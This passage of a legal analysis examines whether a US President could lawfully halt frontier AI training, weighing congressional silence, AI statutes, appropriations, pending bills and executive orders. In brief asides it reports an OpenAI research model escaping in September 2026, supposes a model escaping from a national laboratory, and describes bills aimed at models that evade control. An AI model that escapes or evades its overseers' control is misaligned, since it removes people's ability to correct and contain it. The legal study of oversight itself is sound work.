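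These reasons partly answer the argument from *Chadha*. If practice is only evidence of what vague words such as "executive Power" mean, then relying on it does not give congressional silence the force of a statute. That answer fits Frankfurter's concurrence better than *Dames & Moore*, where Rehnquist went further by treating Congress as having consented to a particular suspension of lawsuits. Crediting practice too readily is also dangerous, because each halt that met no resistance would make the next one easier to defend. A contributor to Balkinization (2025), a blog on constitutional law, warned that accumulated practice can erode constitutional safeguards. For now, the government loses this point under either view, because there is no practice of domestic training halts that Congress could have accepted.

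### Silence about a new technology

Congress passed the DPA and IEEPA long before anyone could train a model with 10^26 operations, so a court cannot infer from their silence on training halts whether Congress would have approved of one. Rehnquist's point that Congress cannot anticipate everything protects the President from an inference of disapproval, but it does not show that Congress consented.

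The reasons for crediting practice also fit a new technology badly. A custom has to last before anyone can call it proven or rely on it, and the 10^26 threshold entered federal policy only in October 2023. Respect for a shared reading of the Constitution could in principle develop faster, as *Doing Gloss* allows, but Congress and the President would first have to agree on one. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic comes closest to a first instance, but it claimed statutory authority and concerned finished models. Bradley and Morrison would count the letter that four House members sent him as some evidence that Congress has not acquiesced, though four members cannot speak for Congress.

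The speed of AI development adds another difficulty, because what Congress has been silent about keeps changing. Suppose Congress did nothing about a halt in March that covered a few experimental systems, and the President ordered another in November, when the same threshold covered most commercial models. The government would call this a second use of an accepted power. Developers would reply that Congress had tolerated something much smaller. Courts can compare one withdrawal of public land with the next fairly easily, but two training halts a few months apart might have very different costs and reasons.

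Congress may also be silent because it is still learning about AI, because members are content to leave the matter to the President, because they cannot agree, or because they expect any rule they write to be out of date within a year. *Doing Gloss* gives inaction more weight when Congress is actively dealing with a subject and when the opposition party controls at least one house, since its members then have a reason to object. Silence under those conditions would help the government more, but the government would still need to show a presidential practice that Congress had left unchallenged.

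A President who issued the order without a statute would therefore do better to send Congress a bill on the day of the halt than to rely on its silence. If both houses passed the bill and the President signed it, a statute would support the halt.

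## What Congress's AI laws and spending say about a halt

Since 2020 Congress has passed several laws promoting AI and funded a good deal of AI work. Developers challenging a halt that no statute authorises would argue that this record shows Congress decided development should continue. If a court agreed, the order would move from category two, where Congress has been silent, to category three, where the President wins only if Congress cannot control the subject.

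### What Congress has funded and commanded

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 comes closest to a general federal policy on AI. It requires the President to run a national initiative, and the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) lists four purposes for it. The first two are to "ensure continued United States leadership in artificial intelligence research and development" and to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in the public and private sectors. The other two concern training workers and coordinating research among civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. Among other activities, the President must provide "sustained and consistent support" for AI research through grants, testbeds and access to data and computers.

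Congress authorised more than $6 billion over five years for this work, most of it for the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act imposes duties on the government but not on developers. Its rules of construction protect intelligence agencies' powers but don't mention anyone's power to regulate private research. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031.

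The Act passed as part of a defence bill that President Trump vetoed. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, according to a post on LexBlog. Trump objected mainly to the legal immunity of social media companies and the renaming of army bases, and neither house was voting on AI alone, so the margins are not clear evidence of a mandate for AI.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put much more money into the hardware, appropriating $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. It also gave the NSF's new technology directorate a list of priority fields that starts with "artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances". A chipmaker that takes a subsidy under the Act must agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. So Congress was willing to limit what a technology company did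 with its own factories, but only in exchange for money.

Defence authorisation acts mostly deal with the government's own use of AI. The 2026 act included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes. One set up a Pentagon committee to study systems more capable than current ones, and another required the Pentagon to stop using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

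Congress has come closest to ordering AI training in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and to start work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". It also provided $450 million for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding and $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, the military's cyber-warfare organisation.

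None of these laws gives the government a power to stop private training, and none forbids it to do so.

### The developers' case for category three

Jackson's third category covers Congress's implied will as well as its express will, so developers can argue from the pattern of its laws and spending without pointing to an express ban on halting training. Congress made leadership in AI, including in the private sector, a national purpose and kept funding it under presidents of both parties. When it addressed AI's dangers in 2020, it chose a voluntary framework, and it has never added a power to stop anyone. A President who shut down every large American training run for 90 days would risk the lead that the Act directs him to secure, while foreign competitors carried on.

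*FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) is probably the best precedent for this argument, though it concerned an agency's reading of a statute and not the President's own powers. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed authority over cigarettes because nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four. The agency's findings about the danger would have obliged it to ban cigarettes, yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965 on the assumption that they would stay on sale. In an older farm statute, Congress had also described tobacco marketing as one of the country's greatest basic industries. No law expressly told the agency to leave cigarettes alone, but the Court inferred this from the laws Congress had passed about tobacco.

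Congress has subsidised chips, funded AI research and declared that the country must lead in AI. Developers would likewise argue that Congress did so on the assumption that someone would keep training models.

### Why promoting AI is not the same as forbidding a halt

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the point the developers most need, that Congress has already addressed the question in dispute. Congress's tobacco laws dealt with what the government should do about a product that kills people, which was the question before the Court. They required warning labels and restricted advertising, and the Court described them as a distinct regulatory scheme. Congress has no such scheme for AI training. The voluntary risk framework comes closest, but a direction to write advice for companies is weak evidence that Congress decided nobody may ever compel them.

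The statutes that counted against Truman in the steel seizure case governed seizure itself, and Congress had refused him that power in 1947. But the AI laws concern grants, factories, military software and data. To find a rule about halts in them, a court would have to ask what Congress was trying to achieve and whether a halt would frustrate it. Chief Justice Vinson reasoned this way in his dissent, although he did so in support of the President.

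Either side can use this method. A government lawyer would stress the word "trustworthy" in the second purpose and argue that one disaster could set American AI back by far more than 90 days. The argument may be wrong, but a court cannot refute it from the text of the statute, which has no rule for resolving conflicts between leadership and safety.

Congress has often promoted an industry and restrained it at the same time. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and licensing reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration had a statutory duty to promote civil aviation until 1996, and it still grounded aircraft during that time. These examples show that promoting an industry doesn't rule out restraining it. But they can't supply the president's missing power to halt AI training, because in both industries Congress had written the power to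 stop operations into law.

### What an appropriation proves

Large sums of money are the most striking part of the developers' record, but the Supreme Court's decision in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) explains why courts are wary of such evidence. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when a biologist discovered a small fish, the snail darter, which brought the project under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act required federal agencies to ensure their projects did not jeopardise an endangered species, and closing the dam would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. Congress knew about the fish but kept funding the dam, and appropriations committees wrote in their reports that it should be completed.

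The Court stopped the dam anyway. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the presumption that one law does not implicitly repeal another applies "with even greater force" when the later law only appropriates money. Members who vote for a budget may assume that agencies will spend it lawfully, and the rules of both houses discourage policy changes in spending bills. If courts read such changes into spending bills, every member would have to search each bill for hidden amendments to other laws. Congress expressly exempted the dam in 1979, which allowed it to be finished.

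*Hill* helps the government most when a halt rests on an earlier statute. If the Defense Production Act covered a halt, developers could not argue that $150 million for AI at the Energy Department had narrowed it by implication. The case applies less directly to an order with no statute behind it, because there is no earlier law for the appropriation to repeal, and developers would cite the money only as evidence of what Congress wants. Burger's practical reasons still apply. A senator who voted for the 2025 budget law was voting on taxes, Medicaid, border security and much else, so the vote is almost no evidence of the senator's views on halting AI training.

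A President could not defend a halt to AI training by pointing to money Congress appropriated for AI safety research. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government argued that Congress had approved the detention of loyal Japanese Americans by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Supreme Court answered that an appropriation can ratify executive action only if it plainly shows a purpose to grant the precise authority claimed.

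On the present record, a court should leave a domestic halt in category two if no statute supports it. The record would count slightly against the President on Rehnquist's spectrum, because everything Congress has enacted on AI promotes more of it. But Congress has not rejected a halt clearly enough to put the order in category three.

### Failed bills and the 99–1 vote

Congress's most famous vote on AI was about a moratorium on state AI laws, not on AI training. The House version of the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the bill became law without it.

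The vote helps neither side much in a case about a training halt. It weakens the broadest version of the developers' argument, because a Congress determined to keep AI free of restraint would hardly have left 50 states able to regulate it. But senators objected to the ban on state regulation for many reasons, including children's safety, artists' rights and the independence of the states. Leaving state legislatures free to pass laws is also very different from letting a President act without a statute.

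Bills that never reach a vote prove even less. On 19 December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced *S. 5616* (2024), which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most advanced AI models. The bill died 15 days later, when that Congress ended on 3 January, so its failure doesn't show that Congress rejected federal review.

In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to rely on a failed proposal because congressional inaction supports "several equally tenable inferences", including that existing law already covers the matter. Even in the tobacco case, the majority said it was relying on the laws Congress had passed, not the bills it had rejected.

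The 1947 vote on seizures was stronger evidence because it helped shape a law that Congress then passed. The developers cannot cite a similar vote on training halts. If anything, the House vote for the Remote Access Security Act weakens their case, because the bill would give the executive more control over AI.

### The bills of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not agreed on any of the many AI bills before it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Another group of senators was drafting a bill that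 would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the deadlock to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

Four proposals bear directly on a power to stop AI systems. The table gives their position on 4 December 2026.

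| Proposal | Status | Power to stop AI work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | July version referred to two House committees; Trahan has since revised it | Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use |
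| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders; officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the last three, and it is the only one of those with a formal Republican sponsor. Its backers were still asking for comments on the text when they announced its outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die and need to be reintroduced.

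#### If Congress enacts a halt power

The emergency procedure in the July version of the FRONTIER Act shows most clearly how a new law would change the Youngstown categories. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model evading control.

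A provisional order based on a preliminary determination could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days. The Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

If the bill became law in that form, an order stopping one company's run after such a finding would fall squarely into category one. A halt to every run above 10^26 operations would not, even though the bill uses that figure to define a frontier model, because the Secretary's finding must concern a particular model. The Secretary also probably could not make a finding about a run that has not begun.

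The bill would make a general halt more vulnerable than it is now. It calls its procedure the exclusive means for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary published by the Canary Institute, notes that this expressly includes the President and guesses that Congress was trying to take back some control from the executive branch. A President who skipped the procedure would be in category three, much like one who wiretaps outside the 1978 surveillance law, which Congress also called exclusive. He might avoid the clause by giving another reason for the halt, such as a foreign state's theft of model weights. A court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

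Trahan's revised bill may not keep these terms. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, although it too would let the government block dangerous models.

The other proposals would set different limits. The MONITOR Act would control the release of models, so developers could argue that Congress had chosen to intervene after training and leave training itself free. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let a Commerce Department centre require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency halting power would be available almost at once. A President who imposed a general limit on capability growth in the third month would be using a power before Congress had said it should begin, and developers would have a good argument that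 the order belonged in category three.

#### If Congress rejects or ignores it

Congress would weaken a President's position most by rejecting the power to halt training while passing other AI measures. If the House voted to strike the emergency power from the SAFE AI Act and both houses then enacted the remaining audit and incident-reporting provisions, the situation would closely resemble that of 1947. Developers could also properly rely on the tobacco case, because Congress would have created a regulatory scheme for dangerous models that left out the power to halt them. A modest safety law could therefore leave the President less room to act alone than he has with no law.

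A defeat on the floor alone would be weaker evidence, though it would carry some weight if the debate had been about whether the executive should be able to stop training. If the bills simply expire in January, a halt order's position under the Youngstown framework would not change. The expired bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, would be some evidence, though not proof, that existing law does not already give the executive that power.

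### Withdrawing federal money and computers

The federal-resources order avoids most of these difficulties because it covers only training that the government funds or hosts. But the laws promoting AI limit this mild order more than they limit a nationwide ban, because they govern how the government uses its own money.

#### Contracts and computers

The order is easiest to justify where it stops work under federal contracts. A standard clause in many of these contracts lets an agency, by written order, stop all or part of the work for 90 days, the same length as the sample halts. The contractor can claim its extra costs, and when the period ends the agency must cancel the stop order, end the contract or get the contractor to agree to more time. Most contracts also let the government end them for its own convenience. The company accepted these clauses when it signed, and the agency uses them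 under procurement laws that Congress passed, so this part of the order belongs in category one.

A halt to AI training on government computers would also be fairly easy to reconcile with the law. Congress requires the Energy Department to open its most powerful supercomputers to outside researchers on the basis of competition and merit, but it has not required the Department to accept any particular training run. If officials refused large training jobs and gave the time to climate models or fusion research, the machines would stay in use and the laboratories would still spend their budgets. An order would be harder to reconcile with the statute if it left the supercomputers idle or removed projects that had already won time under published rules.

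A President might go well beyond the sample order and restrict private training indirectly, by refusing to buy AI services from any company that trained above the threshold. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington let President Jimmy Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines, because it saw a link between the guidelines and economical purchasing. In 1996 the same court struck down President Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced strikers, because labour law allowed employers to do that. No statute gives developers a comparable right to train. But in 2022 another appeals court found that the procurement law probably did not authorise a vaccine mandate for contractors' employees, and a condition aimed at a company's entire research programme would face similar objections.

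#### Grants

A university that already has a grant has more protection than a company that has only applied for one. Agencies can usually exclude large training runs from new awards if the programme's statute leaves them the choice. To stop funding them under an existing award, an agency needs a ground in the award's terms. Federal grant rules let an agency terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", but only to the extent that the law and the award's terms permit, and researchers have disputed how much this allows. The 2014 research pause avoided that dispute by making the pause voluntary for existing grantees.

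The National AI Initiative Act matters for federal research in a way that it does not for private training runs, because it calls for "sustained and consistent support" for that research. A President who ended all federal AI research for a year could not claim to be providing that support. Stopping only the training of large models, while continuing to fund safety tests, smaller models and education, would be much easier to defend. The Act does not set a funding amount for training or name any project that must continue.

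#### Withholding the money

Congress's strongest protection for its spending decisions is a general law on impoundment, the executive's refusal or delay in spending appropriated money. President Richard Nixon impounded billions of dollars for programmes he disliked. When Congress provided $11 billion over two years for sewage works, he had his environmental agency release only $5 billion. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the statute gave the agency no discretion to release less than the full amount.

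By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which leaves a President two lawful ways to hold money back. If he wants to cancel spending, he must ask Congress for a rescission. He may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. If he only wants to delay spending, he must report a deferral, which cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year. The Act allows deferrals only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically provides for them, so a President may not defer spending because he disagrees with the programme.

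A pause in federally funded training could fall on either side of that line. If a model escaped from a national laboratory and the Energy Department withheld money for three months while it rebuilt the security controls, the department could call the escape a contingency. It could also argue that the pause was an ordinary delay in running the programme properly, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, does not treat as an impoundment. If the President withheld the same money for as long because he thought the government should not be building such models, the pause would be an unlawful deferral. The GAO took this view of Trump's hold on military aid to Ukraine in 2020, concluding that the law does not let a President "substitute his own policy priorities" for those Congress has enacted.

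The wording of each appropriation also matters. Congress funds much research in lump sums, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that an agency may generally decide how to divide a lump sum among permissible uses. An agency could move such money from training models to testing them without impounding any of it. The $150 million in the 2025 budget law is different because Congress directly commanded the Energy Department to start work on self-improving models, and refusing would have defied that command. That money was available for new commitments only until 30 September 2026, so an order issued in December could affect only work the Department had already arranged.

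Ordinary research funding is also short-term. The stopgap spending measure that the House took up on 1 September continues the previous year's programmes under the same conditions until 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). It also requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue them. Officials might cite that phrase to justify going slowly with an expensive training run. It would not justify stopping a project, because the measure is meant to keep existing projects going.

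Timing can give the President more power than the Act seems to allow. In August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the funds would expire before the Act's 45-day period ended. The Supreme Court let the freeze continue in September, finding that the government had made a sufficient early showing that the Act barred the aid groups' suit. A President could try to turn a temporary hold on AI training funds into a permanent cut in the same way, by proposing a rescission in August. The timing would not make the cut lawful, but it might leave few people able to challenge it before the funds expired.

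The federal-resources order therefore falls into more than one Youngstown category. Stopping work under a contract clause, scheduling a government computer and dividing a lump-sum appropriation all fall into category one, because Congress lets agencies make those choices. Withholding money that Congress has ordered an agency to spend on training falls into category three. A careful drafter would tell agencies to act "to the extent permitted by law" and to keep spending on AI research that needs no large training run, so that the order's lawful parts could survive a challenge to the rest.

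## What weight executive orders promoting AI carry

President Trump has signed several orders promoting AI, and developers would quote them in any lawsuit against a halt. This might embarrass the government, but it could not put the halt in category three, because Jackson's categories depend on the will of Congress, and a President who contradicts his earlier order has not defied Congress. The orders would affect the category only if Congress wrote their policy into a statute.

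A President can also revoke these orders by signing another one. They matter more as evidence of what Presidents have done and how dangerous they thought AI was. They can also cause problems for an agency that has to carry out a halt.

### Three orders and whom they bind

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. The order makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order three days earlier, but that did not undo what agencies had done under that order. The new order therefore directed officials to find those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed.

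Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is aimed at the states. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and deny some broadband money to the states that have them. In it, Trump declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Developers may get more help from the passage where he wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard and told two advisers to draft a bill. They could argue that he was treating rules for AI companies as Congress's business. The government would answer that asking for a statute does not concede a lack of power, since Truman asked Congress to legislate while he was defending the steel seizure.

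The third order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026), set up a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

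None of these orders requires a developer to do anything, and each ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer therefore could not sue a President for abandoning the "minimally burdensome" policy of the December order. Its lawyers might cite *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the Supreme Court required the executive branch to follow a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor while that regulation remained in force. But the regulation had the force of law and gave the prosecutor specific powers, while the AI orders mostly state goals. The Court also accepted that the Attorney General could have amended or revoked the regulation.

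### Evidence about practice and danger

Frankfurter would have looked at how Presidents had behaved. In the three orders, a President promotes AI, attacks state rules and invites companies to submit to tests. This conduct doesn't support a claim that custom gives the President power to stop training. But the government had no such custom to cite even without the orders, so they do little to weaken its case.

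Executive orders promoting AI could do more harm to a halt order that relies on an old statute, because courts applying the major questions doctrine ask how earlier administrations read the law. Compulsory review was under consideration in the spring of 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security. Trump then chose voluntary review and cited no particular statute, only the general words about "the Constitution and the laws" that Truman had used. Developers could infer that government lawyers knew of no statute that would support compulsion. That inference has limited force, because Trump also had a policy reason to regulate lightly. When he called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China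 (Fortune, 2026).

The orders are most awkward for a President who claims an emergency. A court that followed Jackson or Clark in weighing the gravity of events would ask what had changed since the President last called for speed. The December order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy, and on that account a 90-day halt would help the adversaries. On 29 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI's research model escaped, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If a halt in December cited only that escape, developers would point out that the President had signed a voluntary accord after it happened.

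The government could also quote Trump's orders in defense of a halt. In the June order, he acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and that capabilities are still evolving. The December order could have been more damaging to a later halt. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that a leaked draft dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, but the published version left this out. A halt prompted by a new and specific incident would be easier to reconcile with all three orders than one based on a general fear that Trump could already have acted on in January 2025. A new President would have less to explain, because a predecessor issued the optimistic orders.

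Courts are often reluctant to use a President's earlier words against him. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court considered Trump's statements about Muslims but upheld his entry restrictions because a national security review provided a plausible independent justification. But Trump was acting under a broad immigration statute. If a President relies on an emergency because he has no statute, a court has more reason to examine whether the emergency is real.

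### Why an agency must explain a reversal

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) lets courts set aside arbitrary or capricious agency action, which can include an unexplained change of position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to start treating isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. Under the usual test, which comes from that case, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself in more detail if its new findings contradict earlier ones or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

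A halt would reverse the Commerce Department's position on powerful models, which it has tested by agreement with their developers since 2024. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of unreleased models, as Tillipman (2026) recounts in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. If the Department banned training above 10^26 operations in December, it would have to acknowledge that it had relied on voluntary testing and explain why that was no longer enough.

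Developers would add that they had built data centres in reliance on federal policy, and they could quote the December order's reference to "trillions of dollars of investments". The government might reply that nobody should rely so heavily on a policy the next President can revoke. It might also cite the orders' clauses denying any enforceable rights, but these would not help, because the duty to explain comes from the APA, not the orders.

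The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not require the President to give good reasons for changing his mind. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that he is not an "agency" under the Act because Congress had not clearly said it meant to include him. A court can still decide whether he had the power to order a halt. To challenge the reasons for the halt, developers would look for an agency rule or letter carrying out his order. The 2025 wind-energy ruling would help them, since the agencies in that case lost after giving the President's direction as their only reason.

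This objection would largely not apply to the sample export order, because Congress exempted the Commerce Department's functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Where the objection does succeed, the agency can usually try again with better reasons. The objection also has no bearing on Jackson's categories, since a court could set aside a halt that Congress had plainly authorised if the agency did not explain it.

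### Whether section 3(c) limits a later order

Developers would most often quote section 3(c) of the June order, which provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing new AI models. The Federation of American Scientists and Tech Policy Press both read this as explicitly forbidding mandatory licensing.

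The clause says only that section 3 does not authorise the action. It does not forbid officials to take that action under another law, and section 5(a) of the same order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the clause, but it did not violate the clause's terms because he relied on export-control law.

The administration also gave up very little by including the disclaimer. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt immediately. The disclaimer mattered more politically than legally. Tillipman traces it to a fight over whether a voluntary system would turn into licensing, which had helped derail the May signing ceremony. Both the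 May draft and the final order contained the disclaimer, but the final order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

Section 3(c) therefore describes the June order and does not restrict later ones. Even if Trump had promised in the order never to require licences, he or a successor could have revoked it. The clause would defeat a halt only if an official cited section 3 itself as the source of his power. Suppose the NSA director designated a model that was still in training and told its developer to stop until he approved the run. That would be an advance-clearance requirement for development, which section 3 expressly does not authorise. Calling the order a flat ban rather than a licence or permit requirement would be unlikely to help him, because a section that gives him no power to require permission can hardly give him the larger power to refuse it to everyone.

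### Whether voluntary review became licensing

On 26 June, three weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market, so it had reason to treat a request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the limited release.

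In July a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, though two people familiar with the matter said that the administration was now dictating who got access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by reading the rules, because the administration did not plan to publish the finished framework that companies agreed to at a White House meeting in August (Fortune, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

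The critics describe more accurately how the system worked that summer, at least for OpenAI. Pressure explains why a company obeys, but it does not give the government legal power to command. Tillipman traces the pressure to procurement. The large developers all sell to the government and want to sell more, and they had watched a contract dispute with Anthropic grow into an order, which a court has temporarily blocked, for the whole government to stop using its technology. An agency can make participation in model reviews a term of its contracts, or favour bidders who take part. Such terms rest on procurement law and bind the companies that accept them, but they give the President no power over a developer that sells nothing to the government.

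Companies' cooperation does not create that power either. The steel companies' obedience in 1952 added nothing to Truman's authority. A company that agrees to delay a release temporarily limits its own freedom, but it cannot consent for its competitors or for Congress, whose consent is the kind that counts under *Youngstown*. OpenAI was careful to say that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

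Government lawyers might still argue that the summer's requests began a practice that Congress has tolerated, but Congress can hardly have knowingly accepted the terms of a framework that the administration kept secret. Several senators have written to demand information about it. The known requests also concerned who could use finished models, so they would be weak precedent for stopping a training run.

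The September accord adds no legal authority either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump accurately called the accord "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026), since it created no legally binding rules. If one of the six kept training during a halt, the government could not sue it for breaking the accord.

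### Revoking the orders and halting training on the same day

If the President revoked all three orders and signed the no-statute order later the same day, directing the Commerce Department to enforce it, officials would no longer have one instruction to promote AI and another to stop it. Developers could not argue that the halt violated current executive policy, and section 3(c) would be gone, along with any argument based on *Nixon*. The revocations would not be strictly necessary, because the later of two inconsistent orders prevails, but they would leave the President's lawyers with fewer arguments to answer.

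The main objection would remain. The President would still have no statute authorizing the order, and it would still be in category two. The National AI Initiative Act would remain in force, since only Congress can repeal it. If he signed the DPA order instead, a court would still have to decide whether "allocate" can mean "forbid".

Even if the president revoked his earlier orders promoting AI, developers could still quote them as evidence of what he had believed about AI. Revoking them all in one day would also invite a court to ask what had happened. A halt order that described a particular incident and included findings about the danger would answer that question much better than one that merely announced a new policy.

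Revoking an executive order would not by itself end the Commerce Department's testing agreements, just as agency actions under Biden's order remained in effect after its revocation in January 2025. The Department would still have to explain why it was moving from voluntary testing to prohibition, and citing the President's order would probably not be enough.

Revoking the June order would also withdraw the President's instruction to the NSA to run classified tests of dangerous models. The results of those tests might be his best evidence for a halt. He would do better to revoke the two older orders, amend the policy statement in the June order and leave the testing in place.

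## Halts based on the President's own powers or a foreign agreement

A President who orders a halt without statutory authority must rely on his own constitutional powers. Congress's silence may keep the order out of category three, but it does not give him the power to issue it.

Article II gives the President command of the armed forces and the conduct of diplomacy, and the Supreme Court has long accepted that he may resist a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. He can usually order the Pentagon to stop training its own model, and he can send an envoy to Beijing to propose a joint pause. These powers provide much weaker support for ordering a private company to stop training.

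### Command of the armed forces

A President might argue that a stolen or uncontrolled model could cripple the military's networks, and that a commander must be free to remove such a danger to his troops. Truman's lawyers made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, saying that because he had sent American troops to Korea under his own constitutional powers, he had "affirmative power" to seize the means of producing steel for them.

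Jackson thought no doctrine could be "more sinister and alarming" than one that gave Presidents more power at home when they sent troops abroad. Presidents conduct foreign affairs largely free of control and often in secret, so under such a doctrine they could enlarge their authority over the country whenever they liked.

Justice Jackson found limits on the President's military powers in rarely cited parts of the Constitution. The Third Amendment bars the army from lodging soldiers in a private house in wartime except "in a manner to be prescribed by law", so even a commander who urgently needs housing must first get a statute. The Constitution also leaves it to Congress to provide for calling out the militia against insurrections and invasions. Jackson added that Congress had forbidden Presidents to use the army to execute the general laws unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows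 it. That rule would matter if a developer ignored a halt order and the President wanted to post soldiers at its data centre.

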